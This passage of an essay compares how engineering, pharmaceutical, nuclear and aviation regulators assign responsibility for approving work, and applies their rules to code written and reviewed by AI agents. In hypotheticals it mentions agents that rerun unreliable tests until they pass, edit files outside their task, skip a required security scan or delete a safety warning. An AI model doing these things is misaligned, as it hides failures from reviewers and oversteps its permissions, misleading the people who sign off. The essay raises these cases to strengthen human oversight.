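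The two verdicts are also hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge. For both jobs, Engineer A supplied the information, let the AI produce a draft and then reviewed it. The main difference was how careful the review was. If reviewing finished work were never enough, the board should have rejected the report too, unless a few refining prompts count as involvement in the design. The board seems willing to accept a thorough check, at least when the engineer could have done the work themselves.

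### Checking the output or reproducing it

Professional bodies largely agree that using AI does not reduce an engineer's responsibility. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) reports the same view from 21 interviews with engineering firms, clients, insurers, regulators and others. The institute chose the interviewees for their experience, not as a representative sample. There is less agreement about what the engineer must be able to do.

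NCEES adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. Under it, engineers must assess AI output critically and check it independently before using it. The results should be verifiable, with clear documentation of the methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to the state's licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that Idaho had not made it law.

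*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, also requires records, including the AI's input data and output. It goes further by requiring the engineer to fully understand the results and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The board presents this as an application of its existing rules on responsible charge, so it probably carries more legal weight in North Carolina than the NCEES statement does in Idaho.

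If an AI calculates the load on a beam, an engineer can easily repeat the calculation by hand and compare the two results, but reproducing a program is harder. Suppose an engineer wants to seal the design of a water-treatment plant, and a coding agent has written 50,000 lines of software to control its pumps and chemical doses. The meaning of "capable" determines what North Carolina's test would forbid in this case.

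The board's requirement that the engineer be able to reproduce the program might mean only that the engineer has the skill to write such a program, however long it took. An experienced control engineer would meet that standard, unlike someone from another field. But the engineer would still have to understand the program fully, and just reading its 50,000 lines would take 25 working days at 2,000 lines a day. The requirement is much harder to meet if the engineer must be able to reproduce the program in the time available for the project, since writing it at 100 finished lines a day would take 500 days. The board can't have meant an identical copy, because the agent itself would probably write something different on a second attempt.

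Even the mildest reading, which is the most sensible, would bar an engineer from sealing a large program without having mastered each part. An engineer could not seal a neural network under any of these readings, because training one already involves an AI program and nobody can fully understand the weights.

The NCEES statement is less strict. The engineer could have an independent team test the software on a simulated plant, personally check the limits on chemical doses, and keep a record of the methods and assumptions. These steps might be enough even if no one read all 50,000 lines, although the statement does not cover such a case.

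Most software developers have no engineering licence, so neither text binds them. NSPE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If legislators adopted both this proposal and North Carolina's test, nobody could lawfully approve a neural network that directly affects public safety.

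### What "Signed-off-by" certifies

Some programmers already sign their work by name. Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers, must include a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name and email address. Torvalds writes in *Start documenting the sign-off procedure in SubmittingPatches* that the line is meant to better track who did what, since a change may pass through several layers of maintainers, the people in charge of parts of the kernel.

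By adding a sign-off line, the signer certifies that they wrote the change or have the right to pass it on as open-source software, according to *Sign your work*, a section of the kernel's documentation. The full terms are in the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which other projects also use. One clause, as OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin* reproduces it, covers an unmodified change that the signer received from someone else who had certified it. The signer also agrees that the public record of the contribution, including their name, may be kept indefinitely. The certificate does not cover whether the code works or whether the signer has understood it.

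The duty to understand comes from other rules. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the origin of the code. It requires the person who submits the change to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, they should not submit it, and maintainers may reject it without a detailed review if they do.

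Separating the certificate from the duty to understand helps a large project function. A maintainer can honestly add their name to hundreds of changes because the line covers only where the code came from, and the person who submitted each change has to understand it. This works as long as contributors are honest. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to write up the AI policy, did not commit to enforcing it.

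Kernel developers have also disagreed about how much to record about the use of AI. The Linux kernel documentation for version 7.0 called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. Brauner (2026), in the patch *coding-assistants*, objected that this gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little information, and shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Another developer thought the amount of work the model had done was more relevant, and suggested sample labels, the last of which was for a change in which the model had done everything and the submitter had "no clue" what any of it did. Brauner preferred to let each part of the project make its own rule. By November 2026 the page on AI assistants no longer called for the line, though the general guidelines still instruct contributors to disclose which tools they used. The "no clue" label would be useful to a reviewer,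 but people should not submit changes they don't understand.

### Dividing the work, or refusing to seal it

The best reason to require signers to understand what they approve is that it limits how much they can approve. The signer who faced 60 changes a day would approve only the nine they could understand, and the rest would have to wait.

Understanding also lets the signer answer questions nobody planned for. When the architect asked whether the two-rod design was safe, an engineer who understood the connection would have seen that its load had doubled. A file of completed checks would have helped only if someone had already checked that connection.

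One objection is that no one person can understand a modern hospital or a large program. In Case 86-2, an ethics board ignored this, which put respectable firms in breach of the code, and the board had to back down. A strict rule that people routinely break may be worse than a modest one that they keep, because the public still sees the seal and assumes that someone fully understands the design.

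Engineers can reply that work too large for one person should be divided. NSPE's code allows an engineer to coordinate an entire project and seal its documents if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment have sealed their own. The team with 60 changes a day would need seven signers with about nine changes each, which is expensive but possible.

Dividing work can fail where the parts meet. In the Hyatt case, Duncan and Havens each thought the connections were the other's job. Someone therefore has to be responsible for how the parts fit together, and that task grows faster than the number of parts. Seven parts form 21 pairs that might affect each other, and fifty parts form 1,225. In a well-designed program, the parts in most pairs don't affect each other, but someone has to know which ones do. Missouri's old statute held the engineer responsible for everything they had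 not expressly disclaimed, including any gaps between the parts, but it could not ensure that anyone checked those gaps.

Some work can't be divided into parts that people understand. A neural network is the clearest example, and on a strict view nobody should seal one. This view is consistent, but it would treat a network with ten years of good results like one that nobody had tested, even if the network made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced. Medicine regulators have not been so strict. In the European Union, a Qualified Person certifies each batch without being able to examine every tablet.

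Engineers don't apply the strict view to their own tools either. The engineers in Case 90-6 had presumably never read the source code of their design software, and the board did not ask them to. It wanted them to know the software's limitations and to understand the drawings well enough to recognise a bad one. An engineer can do that for a walkway because the program that drew it is not part of the building, but at the water-treatment plant the program is part of what the engineer must seal.

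## Which industries release products on the strength of records?

An engineer who seals a walkway's design can recalculate the load on it. A weld is harder to check because it can look perfect and still be weak. The surest test is to pull the joint apart, so a factory can't test every weld this way and still have products to sell.

Manufacturers call welding a special process, meaning a step whose result nobody can fully verify afterwards. *Ensuring safe aerospace products worldwide*, by LRQA, which audits manufacturers, also lists heat treatment, coating and soldering. An inspector checks an ordinary part by measuring it and comparing it with the drawing. The *Special Process Handbook* (2024), which the manufacturer CFD Research wrote for its staff, explains that the company measures a special process itself instead of the result.

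The international standard for quality management, ISO 9001, covers these processes in *8.5.1 Control of Production and Service Provision*. A company must validate them, which means showing that they can achieve the planned result, and must repeat the validation periodically. AS9100, the aerospace industry's version of the standard, goes into more detail in *8.5.1.2 Validation and Control of Special Processes*. Where the requirements apply, the company has to:

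1. set criteria for reviewing and approving the process;
2. decide which conditions keep the approval valid;
3. approve the facilities and equipment;
4. make sure that the people are qualified;
5. use specific methods to carry out and monitor the process;
6. decide which records to keep.

Before welding for customers, a company might make trial joints, pull them until they break, and choose the current, speed and filler metal that gave the strongest results. A welder qualifies by making test pieces. The company doesn't break the welds that go to customers, so its evidence for each one is a record that a qualified welder used approved equipment within the chosen settings. If the company buys a different machine, it may have to repeat the trials. The equivalent rule for medical devices, *7.5.6 Validation of processes for production and service provision*, requires companies to approve changes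 to the process and to set criteria for revalidation.

LRQA also counts non-destructive testing, such as inspecting a weld by X-ray, as a special process. A clean X-ray report doesn't reveal a crack that the examiner overlooked, so a company has to trust the examiner's training and equipment, much as a software team has to trust an AI reviewer that reports no faults.

### Why testing cannot show that a medicine is sterile

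Injected medicines must not contain living microorganisms. To test a vial, a laboratory opens it and tries to grow whatever is inside, which destroys the product, so it can test only a small sample. Suppose that 1% of the vials in a large batch are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20. The probability that all 20 are clean is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The contaminated batch therefore passes 82% of the time. In a similar example from 2004 guidance by the FDA, the US medicines regulator, a batch of 10,000 units in which 0.1% are contaminated has a 98% chance of passing, although ten patients could receive a contaminated dose. The test reliably detects only gross failures, such as a batch with a tenth of its units contaminated, which it catches about nine times out of ten.

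Even a large sample can miss rare contamination. To have a 95% chance of catching contamination in 1% of the vials, the laboratory would have to open 299 of them. But the usual target for medicines sterilised in their final container is much stricter, at most a one-in-a-million chance that a unit contains a living microorganism. To have the same chance of catching contamination at that rate, the laboratory would have to open about three million vials, 300 times as many as the whole batch in the FDA's example. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the sterilisation of the medicinal product* (2019) therefore states that testing cannot assure sterility and that only a well-designed, validated and controlled process can.

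The one-in-a-million figure comes from a calculation. *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*, a chapter of the US Pharmacopeia, the American book of standards for medicines, uses the spores of a bacterium that is unusually resistant to heat. In its example, steam at 121 °C kills 90% of them every 1.5 minutes, so a 12-minute cycle reduces their number tenfold eight times. If a unit starts with 100 organisms as tough as these, the expected number of survivors is:

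100 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁶

Microbiologists treat a millionth of an organism per unit as a probability, meaning that about one unit in a million will contain a survivor. If each unit had started with a million organisms, the same 12 minutes would leave a survivor in about one unit in 100. The manufacturer therefore has to know how contaminated the product was before heating, as well as how hot the steriliser became.

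Nobody has observed the one-in-a-million rate. The calculation assumes that organisms keep dying at the same rate when there are too few left to count. Manufacturers add a safety margin by assuming that ordinary contaminants are as hard to kill as the spores, which they seldom are. During validation, they place temperature sensors and spores in the parts of the load that heat most slowly. For steam cycles other than the standard 15 minutes at 121 °C, EMA asks for results from at least three runs.

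### Release without the test

A manufacturer may reasonably ask to skip the sterility test if the sterilisation record is better evidence. EU regulators can allow this under the European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under this approach, called parametric release, the manufacturer releases the batch based on critical measurements such as temperature, pressure and time. It is open only to manufacturers with a history of acceptable compliance, and only for products sterilised in their final container by heat or radiation. Staff must measure the contamination of every batch before sterilisation. Two people, or one person and a validated computer system, must check the sterilisation record independently.

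Annex 17 also prevents the manufacturer from choosing whichever evidence looks better. If the record shows that the steriliser missed its approved settings, the manufacturer cannot use a passed sterility test to justify releasing the batch. This is sensible because a bad batch can easily pass the test. When a manufacturer uses process data in place of a final test, the batch certificate gives the result as "Complies if tested", so a reader can see that nobody ran the test. Ordinary software approvals don't include a comparable disclosure.

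Many biological medicines would not survive steam sterilisation, so their manufacturers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately and combine them in a clean room, which is called aseptic processing. They have no calculation like the one for steam, because a worker with poor technique can contaminate a vial at any moment, and EMA accepts that monitoring cannot reliably eliminate this risk. The FDA therefore expects detailed records of what went wrong during production, including the time and length of every stoppage and unplanned intervention. Investigators have often traced sterility failures to such interventions. Records support release best when the process depends little on the people running it, and in this respect software development is much more like aseptic processing than steam sterilisation.

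### What a Qualified Person certifies

In the European Union, a manufacturer may not sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person, a named expert, has certified it. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which has applied since April 2016. The Qualified Person signs a statement that every manufacturing stage complied with good manufacturing practice and with the marketing authorisation, the official approval to sell the medicine. The signer vouches for the batch's history and doesn't claim to have examined the tablets. American law gives the equivalent task to a department, the quality control unit, which must review all production records before release.

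Before certifying a batch, the Qualified Person must personally ensure that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that they have met any additional duties under national law, and that they record the certification in a register. The register must stay available to inspectors for at least five years.

Annex 16 then lists 21 points for which the Qualified Person is responsible, but which trained staff or outside firms may check for them. They fall roughly into five groups:

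- The company has documented the supply chain, preferably as a diagram, and the ingredients and packaging come from approved sources.
- Auditors have visited the sites that make and test the medicine and its active substance, and the Qualified Person can see their reports.
- The work followed the marketing authorisation, the processes are still in their validated state, the staff are trained, and somebody has assessed the effect of any change.
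- The records are complete, the test results meet the specification, and investigations into the batch have gone far enough to support a decision.
- No complaint or recall stands in the way, and the arrangements for shipping and for safety features on the packaging are in place.

Annex 16 accepts that the Qualified Person has to rely on the company's quality system to cover all this, provided they have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". It does not define "well founded", but its other requirements partly show what the phrase means. Anyone who certifies a batch must have detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for and be able to prove that they have kept their training up to date. According to EMA's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*, a Qualified Person who works remotely still has to show inspectors that they know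 the product and the process, which may require time at the factory.

A Qualified Person may certify tablets whose active ingredient comes from a factory on another continent. They can rely on an outside firm's audit of the factory, but somebody must assess and approve the report in writing, and the Qualified Person must know the result of any audit with a critical impact on quality before certifying the affected batches. EMA also wants companies to ask whether the auditor has financial or family ties to the factory, or used to work there. If the last audit was four years ago and the factory has since replaced its equipment and half its staff, the Qualified Person probably no longer has good reason to rely on it, even if every document is still in the file.

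In addition to paperwork, a certificate normally requires the finished medicine to pass tests. If the medicine comes from a country without a suitable agreement with the EU, a laboratory in a member state has to analyse it again.

Annex 16 also allows the Qualified Person to certify a batch after an unexpected deviation in production, provided that the materials and the medicine meet their registered specifications. The company must investigate thoroughly, correct the root cause and conclude that any effect on quality, safety or effectiveness is negligible. EMA's guidance treats a deviation that recurs after its discovery as a change to the process, and the company must apply to alter the marketing authorisation. The main exception is a temporary one to keep a medicine in supply while the company fixes the problem.

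Several Qualified Persons may divide the work, each confirming the steps at their own site, if they agree in writing on who is responsible for what. The one who certifies the finished batch takes overall responsibility for its correct manufacture. But the company that holds the marketing authorisation remains responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy throughout its lifetime. If a correctly made drug is found to damage the liver five years after it goes on sale, the Qualified Persons' certifications of its batches are still accurate.

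Annex 16 sets no limit on how many batches one person may certify, so a company could overload its Qualified Person, like the reviewer with 60 changes a day. The requirement for detailed knowledge at least gives that person a reason to refuse to certify a batch, and an inspector a reason to ask questions.

The 2015 text of Annex 16 is still current. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) includes revisions to many parts of the GMP guide, but not to Annex 16. Annex 16 was also not on the list of texts under revision that an official of the Irish medicines regulator presented in May 2026 (Neary (2026), in *General Regulatory Update*). However, veterinary medicines have had separate GMP regulations since 16 July 2026, and new EU legislation on human medicines, due to apply from 2028, will repeal the directive that Annex 16 is based on.

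### False test dates at Ranbaxy

False records can mislead a Qualified Person who relies on them. Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic medicines, gave the FDA false information about its stability tests. For these tests, a manufacturer stores samples of a batch and checks them at intervals to show that the medicine will last until its expiry date. Stability data are among the 21 points in Annex 16. Ranbaxy tested some batches of antibiotics weeks or months later than it reported. It also ran some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. In May 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

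Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy employee, exposed the fraud. In 2004 a senior manager asked him to find out whether the company could support the data it had sent to regulators around the world. Thakur's team compared the submissions with the underlying records and found that many of the results had no records to support them. He resigned in 2005 and reported the company to the FDA, which sent inspectors the following year and in 2008 blocked imports of more than 30 of Ranbaxy's medicines.

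Someone who read only the submissions would have seen a complete series of tests at the right intervals. To expose the fraud, somebody had to look at the original data and be willing to report what they found. Protecting the reports against later alteration would not have helped, because the dates were wrong from the start.

EMA's guidance on data integrity describes a subtler way to mislead a signer, in which a technician runs a test several times on a secure system and reports only the run that passed. The guidance therefore recommends that the person checking the data be able to see everything the laboratory generated, including failed and abandoned runs. It also recommends dividing the work so that no individual can falsify data unnoticed. A coding agent that reruns an unreliable test until it passes creates the same problem without dishonesty, and a record of only the final result would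 omit the earlier failures.

### Is software a repeated process?

The obvious objection to applying this model to software is that software teams don't repeat a fixed process. A steriliser treats every batch the same way, so the validation runs are good evidence about the next batch. A coding agent gets a different task each time, and it may do even the same task differently on two runs.

Copying is the part of software production that does repeat, and computers do it almost perfectly. This gives software an advantage over medicine. A team can test a program without destroying it, and customers receive an identical copy, so software has no equivalent of the contaminated vial that the laboratory didn't open. However, the team can test only a small sample of the situations in which people will use the program. The pharmacy chain's tests missed the deleted drug warning because none of them included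 that pair of drugs.

Approving a software change is more like approving the recipe for a new medicine than releasing a batch of it. Regulators assess the recipe and the clinical trials before they grant a marketing authorisation, and the Qualified Person certifies only that the batch followed the recipe. A developer who approves an agent's change usually has no such authorisation to compare it with. If the team hasn't agreed on what the program should do, a perfect record can show that the agent followed the procedure, but not that the procedure led to the right program.

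The calculation behind the one-in-a-million target doesn't apply to AI review of software either. It assumes that the surviving organisms are no tougher than the ones that died, so each further 1.5 minutes in the steriliser kills 90% of those that remain. AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults, so a team can't reach one in a million by adding more reviewers.

Taken too far, though, the objection would also rule out processes that manufacturers already use. Some cell therapies are made from the patient's own cells, so each batch is for one person and starts with different material, yet manufacturers still make and release them under GMP. Welders qualify on test pieces and then weld joints that nobody has welded before. This is acceptable because the qualification covers a defined range of work, such as certain metals and thicknesses.

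A software team could qualify an agent in the same way for a narrow kind of change. If the agent had updated outside components in the company's programs 500 times, the team could count how many updates later caused problems. That record would be useful evidence about the next update, but not about a rewrite of the prescription program. It would also apply only to the model and tools that the team had tested. When a vendor replaces the model behind an agent, the team in effect has a new machine, even if the product's name is the same, and should decide whether its approval still holds.

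Medicine regulators have not settled how to treat AI that can give different outputs for the same input. A draft Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, published in July 2025, would bar such models, including large language models, from critical tasks in medicine factories. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many of those consulted wanted risk-based rules instead of a categorical ban. The draft was still under revision in May 2026, according to *Q & A* (2026) from the Irish regulator, HPRA. When companies use AI for good manufacturing practice (GMP) work, such as writing up deviations, HPRA expects a person or another safeguard to check the output, and holds the company and the staff involved responsible.

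Many of the other rules don't depend on repeating the same recipe. A software team could require the signer to state what they are vouching for, name the checks they relied on, and know when somebody last examined those checks. It could also adopt Annex 17's rule about failed records, so that if an agent skipped a required security scan, the signer could not approve the change merely because the tests had passed.

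The treatment of deviations also transfers well to software. Suppose an agent edits a file outside its assigned task. The signer could still approve the release if the team investigated, found the cause and confirmed that the program met its specification. If the agent did it again in the next release, the team could no longer call it unexpected, and would have to restrict the agent or formally expand its editing permissions.

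None of this would have allowed the pharmacy's developer to release the 4,000-line change as a routine batch. The change affected what the program did, so somebody first had to approve the new behaviour, including every drug warning the program should still give. A record showing that the agent had followed the process and that the tests covered those warnings would have been a good reason to sign only after that approval.

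## How do safety regulators accept software whose code is withheld?

A Qualified Person who doubts a supplier can send an auditor to the factory, but the operator of a nuclear power station who buys an ordinary industrial temperature sensor may find that the maker will show neither its records nor the program inside. Many such sensors are now smart devices, meaning instruments or controls with a built-in microprocessor, whose software the buyer can configure slightly but not change. Operators often have to buy them because nobody makes the old analogue instruments any more. They buy in small quantities, so they have little power to make a manufacturer disclose its files. *Safe Use of Smart Devices in Systems Important to Safety*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023, reports that design information can be hard to get and that regulators have reached only limited agreement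 on how to use these devices safely.

Britain's nuclear rules are unusually explicit about what to do when the code is missing. The plant's operator must demonstrate that a device is safe, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges the demonstration. ONR's inspectors use a guide called *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), also known as NS-TAST-GD-046, which ONR is due to review in December 2026.

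### How the maker worked and what others found

ONR asks for two "legs" of evidence. The first, production excellence, is evidence that the maker worked well at every stage, from the initial specification to the installed system. The maker should have followed accepted standards, run a proper quality system, and had every function tested by people who did not design the product. The second, independent confidence-building measures, consists of checks by a team with no ties to the maker. This team examines the finished software and the maker's production process and tests, preferably with methods that the maker did not use.

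Few commercial products were made with a nuclear regulator in mind, so the first leg usually has gaps. The operator has to fill them with compensating activities aimed at each one. *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device* gives three examples. If the maker has no formal system for tracking versions, it must introduce one. If it cannot show that its tests cover the requirements, it must match each requirement to a test and justify any that it did not test directly. If the design documents no longer exist, the operator can work out what the program does from the source code, provided it can get the code.

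ONR does not let the same check count twice, so if the operator has analysed the source code to make up for missing documents, the independent team must do something suitably different, such as analysing it with another tool. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. By contrast, when an AI reviewer finds five faults, an ordinary software team usually just corrects those five and approves the code.

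Guerra and colleagues, of the consultancy Adelard, tried the approach on a temperature transmitter made by Moore Industries, as a pilot for reactors that Hitachi planned to build in Britain. Moore Industries first agreed terms for access to its commercial secrets, then spent a few weeks answering about 400 questions on how it had developed the device. The assessors visited for three days to go through the answers and the evidence. They found a limited number of gaps, all of which the company could feasibly close.

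The assessors had the source code when they did the independent checks. They searched all of it for common defects, examined whether secondary functions, such as the one for changing settings, could interfere with the temperature reading, and proved mathematically that one fairly complicated function met its specification. But this was a feasibility study, so they did only enough of each check to show that it could work. The manufacturer was also willing, had been through such assessments before and had prepared meticulously, so the pilot gives little evidence of what an unwilling manufacturer would provide.

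Regulators treat secrecy first as a problem of access. Parkes (2022), an official at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains in the presentation *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* that ONR expects the operator's assessors to see the maker's confidential evidence for commercial off-the-shelf products, often under a non-disclosure agreement. The manager who approves the device may never see its code, but can question someone independent of the maker who has.

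### When the code stays secret

Sometimes the maker still refuses. What happens next depends on the device's safety class, which reflects how much the plant relies on it. ONR's guide gives an example of how an operator might grade the evidence:

| Class | Most that the operator can normally claim | Position on source code |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 failure in 100 demands | The operator may justify the device without it if the other checks are broad, for example with additional testing |
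| 2 | 1 failure in 1,000 demands | Statistical testing may stand in for it after all reasonably practicable attempts to get it have failed |
| 1 | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | Analysis of it is among the expected measures, along with statistical testing |

ONR accepts less access only where less depends on the device. Suppose the plant's designers assume that a class 3 device may fail once in every ten demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the device has to act, such as a reactor overheating. Other equipment then has to cope when the device fails, so the plant needs additional protection to make up for the missing evidence. Without a sufficiently robust justification, ONR generally limits the claim for any computer-based system to about three failures in ten demands, which makes the system nearly useless as a safety measure.

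An operator cannot choose to go without the code to save money. ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to obtain the code for every class of device and, if they could get the code for a class 3 device, to analyse it as far as is practicable. For simple devices, an operator may use a certificate from an accredited test house, but according to Parkes it still has to check whether the evidence behind the certificate applies to the intended use. The grading is only an example, and the operator has to justify its own choice of checks.

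ONR warns its inspectors about operators getting around the grading by installing several weakly checked devices and multiplying their failure rates. Three devices that each fail once in ten demands would appear to fail together only once in 1,000, but all three may contain the same mistake. ONR wants the combined claim for such minor systems to be no better than about one failure in ten demands, unless the operator justifies them as rigorously as a main safety system.

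These demands are expensive. *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025) discusses a government taskforce that heard complaints about slow, inefficient and costly nuclear regulation in Britain. Bishop, who also works for Adelard, thinks some of the taskforce's points are valid. Adelard is leading research on lighter checks for simple devices such as pressure sensors, and on how far evidence from the supplier should reduce the need for independent assessment. ONR already allows some trade-off between the two, as long as both legs remain sound.

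### How many tests without a failure?

Statistical testing suits secret software because the tester needs only to run it. Suppose that a system fails on a proportion *p* of demands. The probability that it handles *n* independent demands without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester chooses a small number α, the acceptable risk that a system this bad will pass, and finds the number of tests that brings the probability down to α:

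(1 − *p*)ⁿ = α

*n* = ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01. To show that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 demands, the tester needs:

*n* = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

A target of 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 tests, which matches ONR's figure. At one test a minute, they take 32 days. The same formula produced the 299 vials in the sterility example. A best estimate with 50% confidence needs only about 7,000 tests, but ONR accepts that standard for modelling a plant's overall risk, not for showing that the system itself is good enough.

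The 99% means that a system which failed on 1 in 1,000 demands or more would pass all 4,603 tests at most 1% of the time, not that the system has a 99% chance of being good.

The calculation also rests on assumptions. The tester must draw the demands at random, in the proportions in which they will occur in use, and return the system to the same state before each test so that no result affects another. Someone must know the right response to every demand, which ONR notes can be difficult. The tested software must be identical to the installed software. If a test fails and the maker corrects the fault, the program is new and the tester must start counting again from zero. ONR says the maker must also retest everything if it rebuilds the program with a new version of its compiler, unless it can show that the machine code has not changed.

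The pharmacy chain could hardly use this method for a program that changes every week. Even if it froze the program and tested it on 4,603 typical prescriptions, it might miss the deleted warning. If one prescription in 20,000 contains the dangerous pair of drugs, there is about a 79% chance that none of the tests includes it. The chain could then truthfully report, with 99% confidence, that the program failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 prescriptions. But if it filled 10,000 prescriptions a day, a patient would receive the pair without a warning about every two days. A nuclear protection system rarely has to act, so a failure rate per demand is more reassuring there. Since the tests imitate normal use, they would almost certainly miss a back door that responds only to a secret input.

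### Failures too rare to test

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) thinks that no one can currently justify claiming better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system. The engineers who designed the Sizewell B power station needed its reactor protection to fail no more than once in ten million demands. They combined a computer-based system, for which they claimed one failure in 1,000 demands, with a second system, for which they claimed one in 10,000. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems do not tend to fail on the same demands, and the engineers justified this by making the second system simple hardware. Despite much research, ONR regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems meet this condition. It therefore expects a simple hardware backup where one system is not enough.

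Aircraft designers have a harder target because regulators want a failure that would cause a crash to be extremely improbable, which they usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. For software that runs continuously, the required test time is 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) divided by the failure rate. The test would have to run without a failure for 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years. A thousand computers working in parallel would need about 525 years.

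Two papers from 1993 explained why there is no easy way around this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined the idea of running several independently written versions of a program and having them vote on the output. The predicted failure rate would be tiny only if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson had found that such versions don't, and measuring how often they fail together would take as long as testing for the original target.

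In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that someone who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure should give it only about an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. They also considered proof, good development methods and experience with earlier products, and concluded that none of these could support a failure probability anywhere near one in a billion.

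Service experience helps, but not enough. If a fleet had flown 100 million hours without a software failure, the same formula would give 99% confidence that failures occur less than once in about 22 million hours. Even this excellent record would fall short of the target by a factor of 46, and it would be available only decades after someone had to approve the aircraft.

### What aviation asks for instead

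The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American standards body, published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issues the same text as ED-12C. Engineers first work out what would happen if the software failed, and the severity of the result determines how many objectives the developers must meet. The standard does not assign a failure rate to software. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must verify it. Level D, for failures with minor effects, has 26 objectives, two of which need independent verification. Level E, for failures with no effect on safety, has none.

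Traceability connects these objectives. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that every function must correspond to a documented requirement and that developers must show through testing that the software meets each requirement. The links must work in both directions. Under this system, the pharmacy chain's requirements would have included a warning for the two drugs, linked to a piece of code and a test. After the agent deleted the code, anyone who checked the list would have seen that the linked code was missing, without reading 4,000 lines.

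The developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the program the tests reached. Code that no test reached may mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the program contains code no requirement calls for. At Level A they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, an alarm might sound if the landing gear is up, the aircraft is below 500 feet and the flaps are set for landing. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one in which all three are true, and three in which a different one is false. If the requirements wrongly left out airspeed, more tests of this kind would not reveal the mistake, because they only check the program against its requirements. The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, followed requirements that were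 unsafe.

DO-178C requires developers to review the source code, and at Level A someone other than its author must do much of that work. The regulator reads very little of the code. Its staff, or engineers acting for it, audit the project at several stages and sample the records. The official who approves the aircraft relies on a record that other people read the code, tested it and followed up on what they found.

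### Does a good process show a safe product?

John McDermid, a British specialist in software safety, objected to this reliance on process in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001). Standards prescribe more activities for more dangerous software, but McDermid found little evidence that completing them makes a product correspondingly safer. He argued that developers should start from the dangers of the particular product and present evidence about each. One danger of the pharmacy's program is that it dispenses two incompatible drugs without a warning. Developers would show why that cannot happen or how rarely it would, which a complete set of reviews, plans and minutes might not address.

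ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which outside advisers wrote for the regulator, raises similar doubts about the two legs. It is unclear whether production excellence is meant to show that the maker worked well or that the software is fit for use. The advisers also found no adequate theory linking a technique, such as source code analysis, to a claim about how often the system will fail. The experts who wrote the standards relied on their experience of earlier systems. The advisers add that a practice may improve software on average without having improved the system in question.

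Defenders of process standards can reply that the objection exaggerates the difference. A developer who follows DO-178C produces test results, code reviews and measurements of how much of the code the tests ran, all of which are evidence about the product. Defenders can also point to decades of airline flights with very few accidents in which the software failed to meet its requirements.

Littlewood, Strigini, the computer scientist John Rushby and others later argued that a good process may be poor evidence that a program fails only once in a billion hours, but reasonable evidence that it contains no dangerous fault at all. If a fleet flies 100 million hours in its lifetime, a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives it roughly a 10% chance of ever having a failure. A 90% chance that the software has no dangerous fault would be just as good, and experience with similar projects might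 support that figure. However, if a dangerous fault does exist, it may appear early and in many aircraft, so the first years of service need close attention.

On balance, aviation's record is good evidence for the whole package, as experienced manufacturers apply it to conventional software. It doesn't show which of the 71 objectives are responsible for that record. This matters little while everyone meets all of them, but it becomes a serious problem when a company wants agents to write the code and other agents to review it, because nobody can say which objectives would still provide the same protection. ONR's advisers had this difficulty with machine learning, where they could not work out how to adapt the two legs because nobody had recorded what each was meant to prove. ONR's system still depends less on knowing which process requirements matter, because a device with an excellent process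 record will fail if the independent team finds it full of faults.

### Machine learning in aircraft

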